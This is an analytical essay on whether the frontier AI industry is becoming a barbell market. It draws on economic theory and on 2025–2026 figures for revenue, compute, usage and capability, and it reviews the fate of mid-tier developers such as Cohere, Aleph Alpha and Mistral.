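# Barbell market structure in frontier AI and what it means for safety practice

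## What a barbell market is and why one forms

A barbell market has a few very large firms, many small ones and few of middle size. It is named after the weightlifter's bar, which is heavy at both ends and thin in the middle. In the summer of 2026, some investors and journalists described the AI model business in similar terms, with a handful of giant laboratories at one end, developers who give their models away at the other, and pressure from both on everyone else. If they are right, a handful of companies would in practice decide what counts as careful development, and many small ones might work without regulatory oversight.

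The word fits a market that passes three tests:

1. A few firms take most of the revenue.
2. Many small firms stay in business.
3. The middle shrinks, so that mid-sized firms either lose share or become fewer.

An ordinary oligopoly passes the revenue test but may fail the others. For example, two companies build nearly all the world's large airliners, but they don't have many small competitors. A market with a long tail is closer to a barbell because it has a few giants and many small firms, but like most industries, it also has firms of every size in between. *An Empirical Examination of the "Rule of Three"* (Uslay, Altintig and Winsor, 2010) cites decades of research in which a few large firms dominate and many small ones hold minor positions, with a regularity rare in the social sciences. We should therefore expect this pattern in almost any industry, and finding it in AI proves little.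 The more important test is whether the middle is shrinking, which requires figures from at least two dates.

### Models, weights and the firms that make them

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers, first on huge amounts of text and then on examples and feedback, until the model gives useful answers. Running the finished model is called inference.

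Developers release models as either closed or open-weight. A closed model's weights stay private, and users can reach it only through a service run by its developer or a partner. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. The frontier labs, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build models at or near the highest capability yet reached and keep their strongest ones closed. The best-known open-weight developers are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba's Qwen team. Mid-tier developers, such as Cohere in Canada, also train general models, but they have less capital than the frontier labs and don't offer the lowest prices. Many small firms adapt other developers' models instead of training their own from scratch.

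These groups differ mostly in who pays for training. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) describes the main training run as a large capital expense that a developer bears once per model generation, and inference as a running expense that recurs with every request. Training is therefore a fixed cost, the same whether ten people use the model or a billion. Estimates collected by Grogan rise from about $43,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to $4–5 million for GPT-3, $60–100 million for GPT-4 and roughly $500 million for GPT-4.5 in early 2025.

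Open-weight models let a small firm avoid the cost of training a model from scratch. A company that wants to sell an assistant for tax lawyers can download one, train it a little further on tax documents and run it on rented machines. It pays only for the adaptation and the inference. A mid-tier developer is much worse off, because it pays to train its own model and then has to compete with one that is free to download.

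### Why the leaders stay few

A growing market doesn't always make room for more firms. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton worked out when it does, and Sheldon's *The Biotechnology Sector* (2008) explains the argument with only a little algebra.

In a market where all firms sell the same product, customers spend a total of S and each firm pays a fixed cost ε to enter. If N firms enter and compete by choosing how much to produce, each earns S/N² before the entry cost. Firms keep entering until that profit just covers ε, which gives N = √(S/ε). The market holds ten firms when spending is 100 times the entry cost, and twenty when it is 400 times.

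If firms can also spend on quality, through research for example, and customers will pay more for a better product, then each firm partly chooses its total sunk cost, F, which is the money it cannot get back by leaving. Entry still stops where S/N² equals F. But a better product earns more in a bigger market, so each leader raises its spending, its rivals have to match it, and F rises with S. If both quadruple, N stays the same.

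How many firms survive then depends on how quickly the returns to quality spending diminish. In Sutton's model, a higher value of the parameter γ means that the cost of each further improvement rises faster. In the simplest case, the number of firms, N, satisfies N + 1/N − 2 = γ/2. Once the spending race has begun, the market has room for four firms if γ is 4.5 and ten if it is about 16, however large the market grows. Economists call this kind of quality spending an endogenous sunk cost because competition determines how large it is.

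The argument depends on two conditions. The first is that spending wins customers. Where it barely does, the market fragments as it grows, as in the simple case. The second, which Sheldon takes from Sutton's later work, is that either the industry's products are close substitutes or research on one of them also improves the rest. An industry with many unrelated lines of research can spend heavily and still have many firms. General-purpose AI models look like a natural candidate for escalation under the second condition, since one training run improves the same product's coding, translation and contract drafting.

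Grogan's polemical paper disputes the first condition, claiming that heavy training spending gives no lasting protection. DeepSeek matched an OpenAI reasoning model in January 2025 at a reported training cost under $6 million, and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less initial computation than GPT-4.5. Neither fact quite refutes Sutton's argument. DeepSeek's figure covers one run and leaves out the salaries, data and failed experiments around it. Grogan attributes GPT-5's improvement to later stages of training, which OpenAI also had to pay for before the first sale. Imitation is a more serious problem for Sutton's model, which assumes that every firm pays for its own quality. If rivals can come close to the leader a few months later for a fraction of the money, the leader's spending buys only a few months' lead, and the race continues only while customers pay a premium for that lead.

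Outside AI, the evidence for Sutton's mechanism is fairly good. Sutton's book compares twenty food and drink markets across six countries. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, found support for most of the predictions, including the central one that where sunk costs are endogenous, minimum concentration is higher and falls more slowly as the market grows. American supermarkets are the closest example to a barbell. Ellickson (2007), in *Does Sutton apply to supermarkets?*, divided nearly the whole United States into 51 local markets and found that four to six firms took most of the sales in each, whatever its size. Larger markets did have more firms, but the additional ones were all low-quality stores on the fringe. This evidence meets two of the three tests, but it can't show whether a middle once existed and then shrank, because it only compares places.

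### Room for specialists

In the basic version of Sutton's model, all the survivors choose the same quality, so it explains the giants but not the many small firms. In 1985 the sociologist Glenn Carroll proposed a mechanism for the small firms, called resource partitioning. As Uslay and colleagues summarise it, a rich and varied market first attracts many generalists, firms that try to serve everybody. They all compete for the centre of the market, which has the most customers and where large scale cuts costs most. The biggest generalists win and the smaller ones fail. This leaves customers with unusual tastes poorly served, and specialists move in. As the centre becomes more concentrated, the failure rate rises for generalists and falls for specialists.

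American brewing is the standard example. A few national brewers came to sell most of the country's beer, nearly all of it pale lager for the same drinkers, and the regional brewers who had competed for those drinkers mostly disappeared. Microbreweries then emerged to make the styles the national brewers had neglected. Anheuser-Busch had the money and technology to brew those styles too, but its early attempts mostly failed. Uslay and colleagues cite this as a case where customer loyalty protected specialists from imitation.

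In the same school of research, Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1977 that when large organisations enter a field, "those in the middle of the size distribution are trapped," because whatever a mid-sized firm does to compete with large firms weakens it against small ones, and vice versa. A later study found that credit unions in an intermediate size range were markedly more likely to fail or merge than the smallest or largest ones.

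This research supports only a cautious prediction about AI. The evidence for resource partitioning comes from studies of single industries (newspapers, wineries, film companies and others), which show that it happens but not how often. Hannan and Freeman also limited their claim to stable environments, and the AI industry is not stable. It is also not obvious that AI has customers like those loyal to microbreweries. A hospital choosing a model probably doesn't care whether a small company made it, but it may care a great deal about keeping patient records on its own machines, which open weights permit and closed services seldom do.

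### Stuck in the middle

Business strategists have described a similar pattern in profits. Michael Porter argued in 1980 that a firm does well by having the lowest costs, offering something distinctive, or concentrating on a narrow group of customers. He called a firm that commits to none of these "stuck in the middle" and argued that it earns less. In *The Rule of Three* (2002), Jagdish Sheth and Rajendra Sisodia argue that mature industries settle into three generalists, each with at least 10% of the market, and a number of specialists with under 5% each. They say firms between 5% and 10% are in "the ditch", too small for economies of scale and too broad for a niche.

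Uslay and colleagues ran what they describe as the first empirical examination of the rule, on more than a thousand American firms in each of two years. Exactly three generalists was the commonest arrangement, but it held in only 62 of 152 industries in 1997 and 74 of 165 in 2002. On profits, measured as operating income as a percentage of assets, the ditch is plain in one year and hard to find in the other:

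| Share of the market | 1997 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more (generalists) | 10.6% | 12.4% |
| 5% to 10% (the ditch) | 6.3% | 11.8% |
| Under 5% (specialists) | 13.6% | 10.6% |

In 2002 the firms in the ditch earned slightly more than the specialists, and neither of that year's gaps is statistically significant. Uslay and colleagues still consider the rule broadly confirmed, because three-year profits, share prices and regressions mostly go in the direction it predicts. But the 2002 figures for specialists are inconsistent. The average for the whole group is 10.6%, which is higher than the average for either of the two parts into which the paper divides it (2.1% and 8.8%). Unless the two comparisons used different firms, one of them contains a mistake.

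The limits of the sample matter even more for AI. It excludes industries younger than fifteen years, on the reasoning that the rule applies only to mature ones, and the market for large language models has existed for barely half that time. It also covers only companies that file accounts with the US securities regulator, which excludes most small private firms. The test classifies firms by market share alone, so it counts a company with 3% of the market as a specialist even if it sells a full range of general products, which is the kind of company Porter had in mind. Many mid-tier AI developers are probably in that position.

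Small specialists can be numerous and still do worse than the barbell picture suggests. In 1997, those with less than 1% of their market earned a 3.6% return on assets, compared with 21.9% for those with between 1% and 5%.

### The "death zone" claim

In July 2026, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* applied a version of this picture to AI. Its evidence was that companies were moving routine work to cheap Chinese open-weight models and saving premium models for their hardest problems. An unnamed investor expected open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' requests and thought the remaining 5% might go to OpenAI or Anthropic.

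The strongest statement came a month later in a Fortune commentary, *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026). Minevich placed the death zone between the frontier and the cheapest models, covering anything "neither clearly the best nor clearly the cheapest," and predicted that "the middle does not survive 2027." Part of the evidence is a split on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of competing models. Anthropic handled about 12% of the text there and collected roughly half of the money, while cheap open models handled most of the text.

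Minevich is an investor, a strategic partner at the venture firm Mayfield and a shareholder in several start-ups. He advises companies to build their advantage in products on top of cheap models, which is what many start-ups sell. This possible conflict of interest is a reason to ask for better evidence than one platform's traffic, though it doesn't make him wrong. Most of his warning is for companies that buy AI, and he names no mid-sized developer that has failed.

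Sutton's earlier work also gives a theoretical reason for doubt. Shaked and Sutton (1983), in *Natural Oligopolies*, considered which products buyers would choose if each were priced at the cost of producing one more unit. If a better product costs only slightly more to make, every buyer prefers the best one at those prices, and competition among the top few firms pushes prices so low that the others cannot cover their costs. If costs climb steeply with quality, buyers disagree about which product is the best deal, and a new firm can always fit between two existing ones. Minevich gives prices of $5.00 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and $0.14 for DeepSeek's V4 Flash. If much of that gap reflects what the models cost to run, there should be customers for something in between.

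A barbell market is defined by the size of its firms, whereas Minevich's zone is defined by price and quality, and large firms can make cheap models. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, three of the largest technology companies in China, are among the developers of the cheap models that lead on OpenRouter. Nvidia gives away its Nemotron models and expects them to increase demand for its chips and software, so the models need not pay for themselves. A mid-tier developer that cuts its prices may therefore be competing with far larger companies. The small firms in this market are mostly the ones that adapt the weights after release.

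## How AI developers compare in money, computing power, use and capability

The AI industry looks like a barbell in revenue, but much less like one in use on OpenRouter or in model capability. Anthropic and OpenAI take more than half of the world's generative AI revenue. Yet in July 2026 neither had a model among the five most used on OpenRouter, and the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones.

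### Money

The research institute Epoch AI collects figures on developers' revenue. In August, *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) put annual revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic and more than $40 billion for OpenAI. Both figures are run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Estimates cited in the paper put the generative AI industry's revenue at $175 billion to $200 billion, which gives the two companies between 50% and 60% of the total. Every other dedicated model developer, including the independent Chinese labs and Mistral, was below $1 billion at last count, so OpenAI earned at least forty times as much as the next dedicated developer.

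Revenue figures for the two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, are only roughly comparable because the companies count sales through cloud companies differently. Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the part it receives. If a customer pays $100 for tokens and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 and OpenAI records $80.

Anthropic has since listed on the stock market, and its filing with the US securities regulator shows revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is a pace of $68 billion a year, in line with the August estimate. By the end of October the run rate was about $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI is still private, and its figures come mostly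 from announcements and leaks. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), which includes a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year.

A bigger weakness is that such comparisons leave out some companies. They rely on Epoch AI's *AI companies* database, which concentrates on firms that do little besides AI and has no entry yet for Alibaba. Google's AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest of its business. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* partly fills the gap for China with a one-line finding that the country's six leading AI firms together earned about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic did in October 2026. Epoch's count includes indirect income from cloud services and advertising.

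Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that Anthropic took 40% of business spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. A research firm surveyed 495 American executives for them in November 2025, and they weighted the answers by how much AI each executive's company used.

Economists often summarise such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. Here the three leaders alone give

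40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770.

The other 12% adds 144 if a single firm has all of it and 12 if twelve firms have 1% each, so the total lies between 2,770 and about 2,910. Under the 2023 merger guidelines of the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission, a market above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated. This market is also above the 2,500 threshold in the 2010 guidelines.

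By the same arithmetic, the HHI is nearly the same whether the last 12% belongs to one mid-sized firm or to many tiny ones, so it can't test for a barbell. The size of the remainder over time is more useful. In 2023 the same three companies had 50%, 12% and 7%, which left 31% for everyone else, against 12% two years later. This drop is consistent with the shrinking middle that the barbell claim needs, but some of it came from Meta, which is a very large company and not a mid-sized one. Meta's Llama models were the most popular open-weight models among businesses, and Tully and colleagues attribute part of the decline in open models' share to Llama's stagnation.

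Tully and colleagues work at Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic. The venture firm a16z invests in OpenAI, and in its survey of 100 executives at very large companies, OpenAI had about 56% of spending (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). The sample wasn't random and left out coding start-ups, which spend heavily on AI. The sources differ on which company leads, but this doesn't affect the finding of high concentration, since a 56% share alone contributes 3,136 to the HHI.

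Capital is even more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of all venture money committed to American start-ups, across all industries, in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook data in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*. At the end of 2025, Tully and colleagues had put the share going to "a handful" of frontier labs at nearly half. The two counts may not cover the same deals, and a couple of very large funding rounds can swing a half-year figure. Venture data also excludes what Google, Meta and Alibaba spend on their own labs. It is most useful as a measure of how hard it has become for independent developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic to raise money.

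### Computing power

Developers rarely disclose how many chips they use. Epoch estimates it from the electrical capacity of their data centres, their spending on cloud services and financial filings. The unit is the H100-equivalent, which compares a chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre processor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025:

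| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Computing power is spread far more evenly among developers than revenue. Elon Musk's xAI earned less than $1 billion a year before SpaceX bought it, but it had about a third of OpenAI's computing power. Anthropic had ample revenue but too few chips. By May 2026 it had agreed to rent all of one xAI data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

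The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million that Epoch AI's reference estimate puts in operation worldwide at the time. If new chips take six months to install instead of three, the world total falls to 12 million and the five developers' share rises to about half. Recommendation systems, image generators, smaller language-model developers and companies that run open-weight models use much of the rest. Their share may shrink, since OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. In what Epoch AI calls a naive illustration, two leaders that start with a combined 20% and keep growing at those relative rates would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

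OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so ownership of computing power has to be measured separately from its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies had just over 5%, and their share was falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch thinks smuggling is too small to change the result much, and it doesn't estimate the rentals.

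These data barely cover the middle of the market. Epoch has estimates for only five users, all of them American and very large, partly because its researchers know the American industry best. The estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from one million to two and a half million because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips among the lab, its cloud customers and its other products.

### Use

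OpenRouter publishes weekly counts of the tokens that pass through it, one of the few public records of which models people choose. In mid-2026, open-weight models handled 69.1% of the tokens that the investor Tomasz Tunguz could classify as open or closed (*The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, 2026). Chinese labs' share of usage rose from about 2% in mid-2025 to more than 50% a year later, according to Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth*. DeepSeek's share of open-model use fell from nearly 80% in early 2025 to 40% by December (Tunguz, 2025), and the lead among open models has changed hands several times since.

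By Minevich's rounded figures, Anthropic processes 12% of the tokens on the platform and receives half the money spent there. Everyone else processes the other 88% for the other half, so Anthropic earns about 7.3 times as much per token as the rest.

Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026), with data to April, gives slightly different shares, 12.3% of tokens and 46.3% of dollars, which lower the ratio to about 6.1. Its dollar figures are also estimates, calculated by multiplying each developer's tokens by its current average price. Not all frontier labs charge high prices. In the same data, Google's tokens cost an average of $1.12 per million, less than Xiaomi's at $1.47.

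OpenRouter is a small part of the market. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimated that its revenue was running at about $140 million a year in July. OpenRouter keeps roughly 5% of what customers spend on tokens, so customers were spending about $2.8 billion a year through it, less than 3% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earned together. The platform has grown quickly since then, but Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) put OpenAI's sales there at $2.4 billion a year in late November, about 5% of OpenAI's total.

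OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who can switch models in minutes and compare prices every day, so they are more likely than most to choose cheap models. ChatGPT subscriptions, direct contracts and Google's own apps don't pass through OpenRouter. Among the businesses that Tully and colleagues surveyed in late 2025, open models had only 11% of use and Chinese ones 1%. Some of the difference between the survey and OpenRouter must be due to timing, because use of Chinese models on OpenRouter rose sharply a few months later.

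OpenRouter's data also leave out a lot of open-model use, including everything that companies run on their own machines. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Fireworks, a firm that hosts open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August. Vantage's figures imply that all of OpenRouter was processing about 37 trillion a day three months later.

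Anthropic's accounts show some pressure from cheap models but don't suggest that it is losing much business to them. Price cuts and discounts cost the company about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, as Nolan reported, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

### Capability

No single benchmark can compare the models of 2023 with those of 2026, since the old tests are now too easy and the new ones would have been hopeless for earlier models. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this with a method from exam scoring. It gives every model an ability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

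1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because many models share at least some benchmarks, fitting all these numbers together puts the models on one scale, even those never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch fixes the scale by setting GPT-5 at 150 and Anthropic's older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones. By May 2026 it was reporting an average lag of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. That is a sizeable gap, roughly equal to OpenAI's gain between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

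The change from three months to four is too small to count as a trend. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges overlap, at 148 to 159 for Kimi and 151 to 161 for Gemini, so it is not certain that the older model was better. The lag in a particular skill can also differ from the average. Epoch AI estimates that it is six to seven months in cyber tasks.

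Cloutier and colleagues conclude, more dramatically, that the time open models take to catch up halves with each new generation. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long an open model took to match the closed model that began each one. This took eight and a half months for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and between five and six months for models that carry out long tasks as agents. Their result is compatible with Epoch's because they measure the time taken to match the first closed model of an era, and the leading models have improved by then. Their choice of eras and benchmarks also involves a good deal of judgement. Kimi K3 scores higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 in their own tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work, and they point out that developers can train a model on tasks closely resembling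 a public benchmark.

All these lags are measured between release dates, but frontier labs may hold a finished model for months. OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after completing it. If Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, as Cloutier and colleagues suppose, 114 days passed before it released Fable, which is nearly as long as Epoch's entire four-month lag. Open-weight developers presumably wait too, but if they wait less time, the frontier labs' private lead is larger than their public one. Labs spend part of the wait on safety testing, so a lab that tests for longer gives its followers more time to catch up.

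### Large companies with open weights

It is tempting to put closed giants at one end of the barbell and small open-weight developers at the other. But many companies release both kinds of model:

| Company | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss-120b |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma 4 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Llama 4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Qwen3-235B |

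Developers decide whether to release each model openly, so openness doesn't indicate a company's size. Firms with both open and closed models tend to keep their better ones closed. In one week of August 2025, OpenAI openly released gpt-oss-120b, which scores 140.8 on Epoch's index, and began selling access to GPT-5, which scores 150.

Tencent, Xiaomi and Nvidia are also very large companies with open models. Fortune (2026) reported that Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, says it trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese-made chips.

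Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax are closer to being small open-weight developers, with revenue below $1 billion when last counted. Still, a firm that can train a model within a few points of GPT-5 is much larger than a ten-person start-up that adapts its weights. By revenue and spending, these developers belong somewhere in the middle of the industry, and they differ from mid-tier developers such as Cohere mainly in their low prices. If they last, the industry will still have a middle tier, but its business model and nationality will have changed. Their survival may depend on government support as well as customers. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) judge that the Chinese government's support has played a substantial part in the success of the country's open-weight models, and they see no guarantee that it will continue.

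Oversight rules based on developer size would cover different companies from rules based on open weights. A rule that exempts small developers would still cover Alibaba's open models but might not cover Moonshot's. A rule aimed at open weights would apply to OpenAI.

Firms that adapt other developers' models depend on those developers' release decisions. Meta's Llama was the leading open-weight family among businesses in 2025, but in April 2026 Meta offered its Muse Spark model only as a service. Adapters can keep using weights they have already downloaded, but developers have no obligation to release the weights of the next version.

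### How followers stay close

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with about a twentieth of the world's AI chips. The usual explanations are distillation, efficient design and published methods. All three let developers imitate advances with fewer resources than it took to discover them, which is the weak point in applying Sutton's argument to AI.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A follower sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It needs only access to the other developer's service, not the model's weights. This can save much of the expense of finding good training examples and working out which kinds of reasoning succeed. Cloutier and colleagues cite distillation as one reason that nothing stays secret for long.

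How much distillation explains is disputed. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in early 2025, but outsiders can't easily tell how much of a model's ability came from copied answers rather than its developer's own work. Distillation also involves a delay, since a follower can't question a model before its release. And copying alone doesn't easily explain a model that outperforms the one it copied. If Kimi K3 is better than Fable 5 on the SemiAnalysis tests, Moonshot either added something of its own or trained for tests of that kind.

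Efficient design reduces the arithmetic needed for a given result. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B uses a design called a mixture of experts, in which only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters are active for each token. The model can store a lot of knowledge while doing about a tenth of the calculation its full size would require. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and that OpenAI used about eleven times as much, 6.6 × 10²⁵, for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2, and GPT-5 scored 150.

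That comparison makes the follower look better than it should. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and Moonshot's model came out almost six months later, when developers knew more about how to train one. Like DeepSeek's reported training cost, both estimates also leave out earlier experiments. Epoch found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and other research rather than final training runs. A follower that already knows which experiments worked can skip many of the failures. Efficient designs can explain why followers are cheap to run, but they can't by themselves explain why the gap stays narrow, because the frontier labs can use them too.

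Followers learn from published research which methods to pursue. OpenAI had published work on rewarding a model for each correct step in its reasoning before it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. By summer 2024, every major lab was publishing on how to improve answers by giving a model more time to compute, according to Cloutier and colleagues. DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, four months after o1-preview. R1 was still behind, but an updated version closed the gap in May 2025. It is unclear how much followers learn from papers and how much from studying the finished product, a practice that would continue even if the labs stopped publishing.

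Access to published research and computing power is not enough to keep a developer at the frontier. At the end of 2025, Meta owned about twice as much AI computing power as all Chinese companies combined and could read the same research, but its Llama 4 had fallen behind the frontier that year. Meta came close again only with Muse Spark, which scores 155.1 on Epoch's index, a point below the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had released a month earlier.

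## Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Mistral and AI21: is the middle shrinking?

The middle of the AI market is shrinking relative to the top. Since 2024, even a mid-tier developer whose revenue grew sevenfold has fallen much further behind the leaders. Whether the number of mid-tier firms has fallen is less clear. Several gave up training general models, but Cohere and Mistral have raised more money than ever, helped by governments that want a domestic supplier. Investors have also funded new competitors.

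### The hiring deals of 2024

The first companies to leave the middle were three American start-ups that had been training their own models. Between March and August 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Google each hired the leaders of one of them and paid to license its technology instead of buying the company.

Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. Nine months later Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its 70 employees, and reportedly paid about $650 million. Inflection's new management turned to business software and said it would stop competing to build the most advanced models.

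Adept was building agents that could operate other software. In June 2024, Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, and about two-thirds of its staff, and reportedly paid a licence fee of about $330 million. Adept said it would have had to devote much of its attention to raising money if it had kept building its own models. About 20 people stayed to work on the product.

Character.AI lets people chat with invented personalities. In August 2024, Google rehired Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, along with about 30 of the company's 130 employees, and reportedly paid $2.7 billion. Character.AI then stopped training large models from scratch and built on other developers' models.

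All three start-ups survived their deals, but they moved from the middle of the market to the small end. In September 2024, Britain's competition regulator decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff counted as a merger, then cleared it because Inflection was not a strong competitor. By that reasoning, merger law does little to preserve the middle of the market, because the firms most likely to accept such an offer are weak competitors.

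### Aleph Alpha's retreat

Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019, was Germany's best-known attempt to build large language models. In November 2023 it announced $500 million in funding from backers including SAP, Bosch and Schwarz Group, which owns Lidl. Within a year it had largely given up on general models and, according to The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin*, turned to helping companies and public bodies use AI models from any developer.

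Aleph Alpha probably never had $500 million to spend on models. Futurum Group's *Cohere Acquires Aleph Alpha* puts its total funding at about $533 million, but Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, counts only $126 million of venture money. According to German press reports, much of the 2023 funding consisted of research grants and expected orders rather than payment for shares, which explains most of the difference.

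Aleph Alpha still develops small, specialised models, and in October 2026 it released one called Kolibri for public administration and industry, according to dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026).

### The merger with Cohere

Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their plan to merge in April 2026 and signed the agreement on 16 September. Press reports valued the combined company at $20 billion. Cohere's shareholders are to receive about 90% and Aleph Alpha's about 10%, so Cohere is effectively buying Aleph Alpha. At that valuation, Aleph Alpha's share is worth about $2 billion, a third less than the roughly $3 billion that The Next Web gives for 2023. Cohere's share is worth about $18 billion, up from $7 billion a year earlier.

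The deal needed approval from shareholders and regulators. When they signed, the companies expected to complete it by the end of the year (Riehl, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (McLauchlan, 2026) described Cohere as still "in the final steps" of the acquisition on 29 October.

Cohere sells models and software to businesses and governments. Sacra's *Cohere* reports that about 85% of its revenue comes from private deployments, in which the customer controls the data and where the model runs. Its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its continuing contracts, rose from $62 million at the end of 2024 to $240 million a year later. BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR* attributes the second figure to an investor memo obtained by CNBC. CNBC also reported growth of more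 than 50% a quarter throughout 2025, which is inconsistent with those figures because four such quarters would have turned $62 million into more than $310 million.

Cohere says its recurring revenue grew by more than 165% in the year to September 2026, but it gave no total (Dina, 2026, *‘Frontier fatalism’*). If revenue grew at an even pace through 2025, the total is now about $450 million.

Cohere is raising up to C$7 billion (about US$5 billion). Schwarz Group leads the round with the €500 million it promised in April, and Canada's government has agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion. Cohere hasn't disclosed how much it has already secured, though its finance chief said the first stage covered "most of it". Bloomberg's valuation of $20.5 billion excludes the new money, while Cohere's own figure of C$35.7 billion seems to include it. At Cohere's figure, Canada's full investment would buy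 about 4.5% of the company.

Germany's government plans to buy a stake in Cohere for a symbolic one euro, with special rights attached, according to the news agency dpa's *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*. The government is also considering a larger stake, according to *Bund prüft größere Beteiligung an KI-Anbieter Cohere* (2026).

Some of Cohere's backers are also its suppliers or customers. According to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), the merged company will offer its products on Schwarz Group's cloud, STACKIT. Nvidia, another investor, makes the chips that AI developers need, and the German government is due to become a major customer. Their money shows that they want Cohere to exist, but it is weaker evidence that Cohere could win the same business in open competition.

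### Mistral and AI21

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, has grown without a merger. *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led a September 2025 funding round that valued Mistral at $14 billion, or about €12 billion. A year later, Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of €21 billion. It intends to seek further funding and to have six times as much computing capacity within a year, according to *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

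Mistral sells closed models and gives others away, and it appeals to many customers mainly because it is neither American nor Chinese. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argues that whoever owns a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available, so Europe would become dependent if it stopped building its own models. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, thinks Europe has more to gain from using frontier AI than from building it. If her view prevails, Mistral could lose much of its political support. For now, investors keep funding Mistral even though its models are neither the best nor the cheapest, which fits poorly with Minevich's "death zone".

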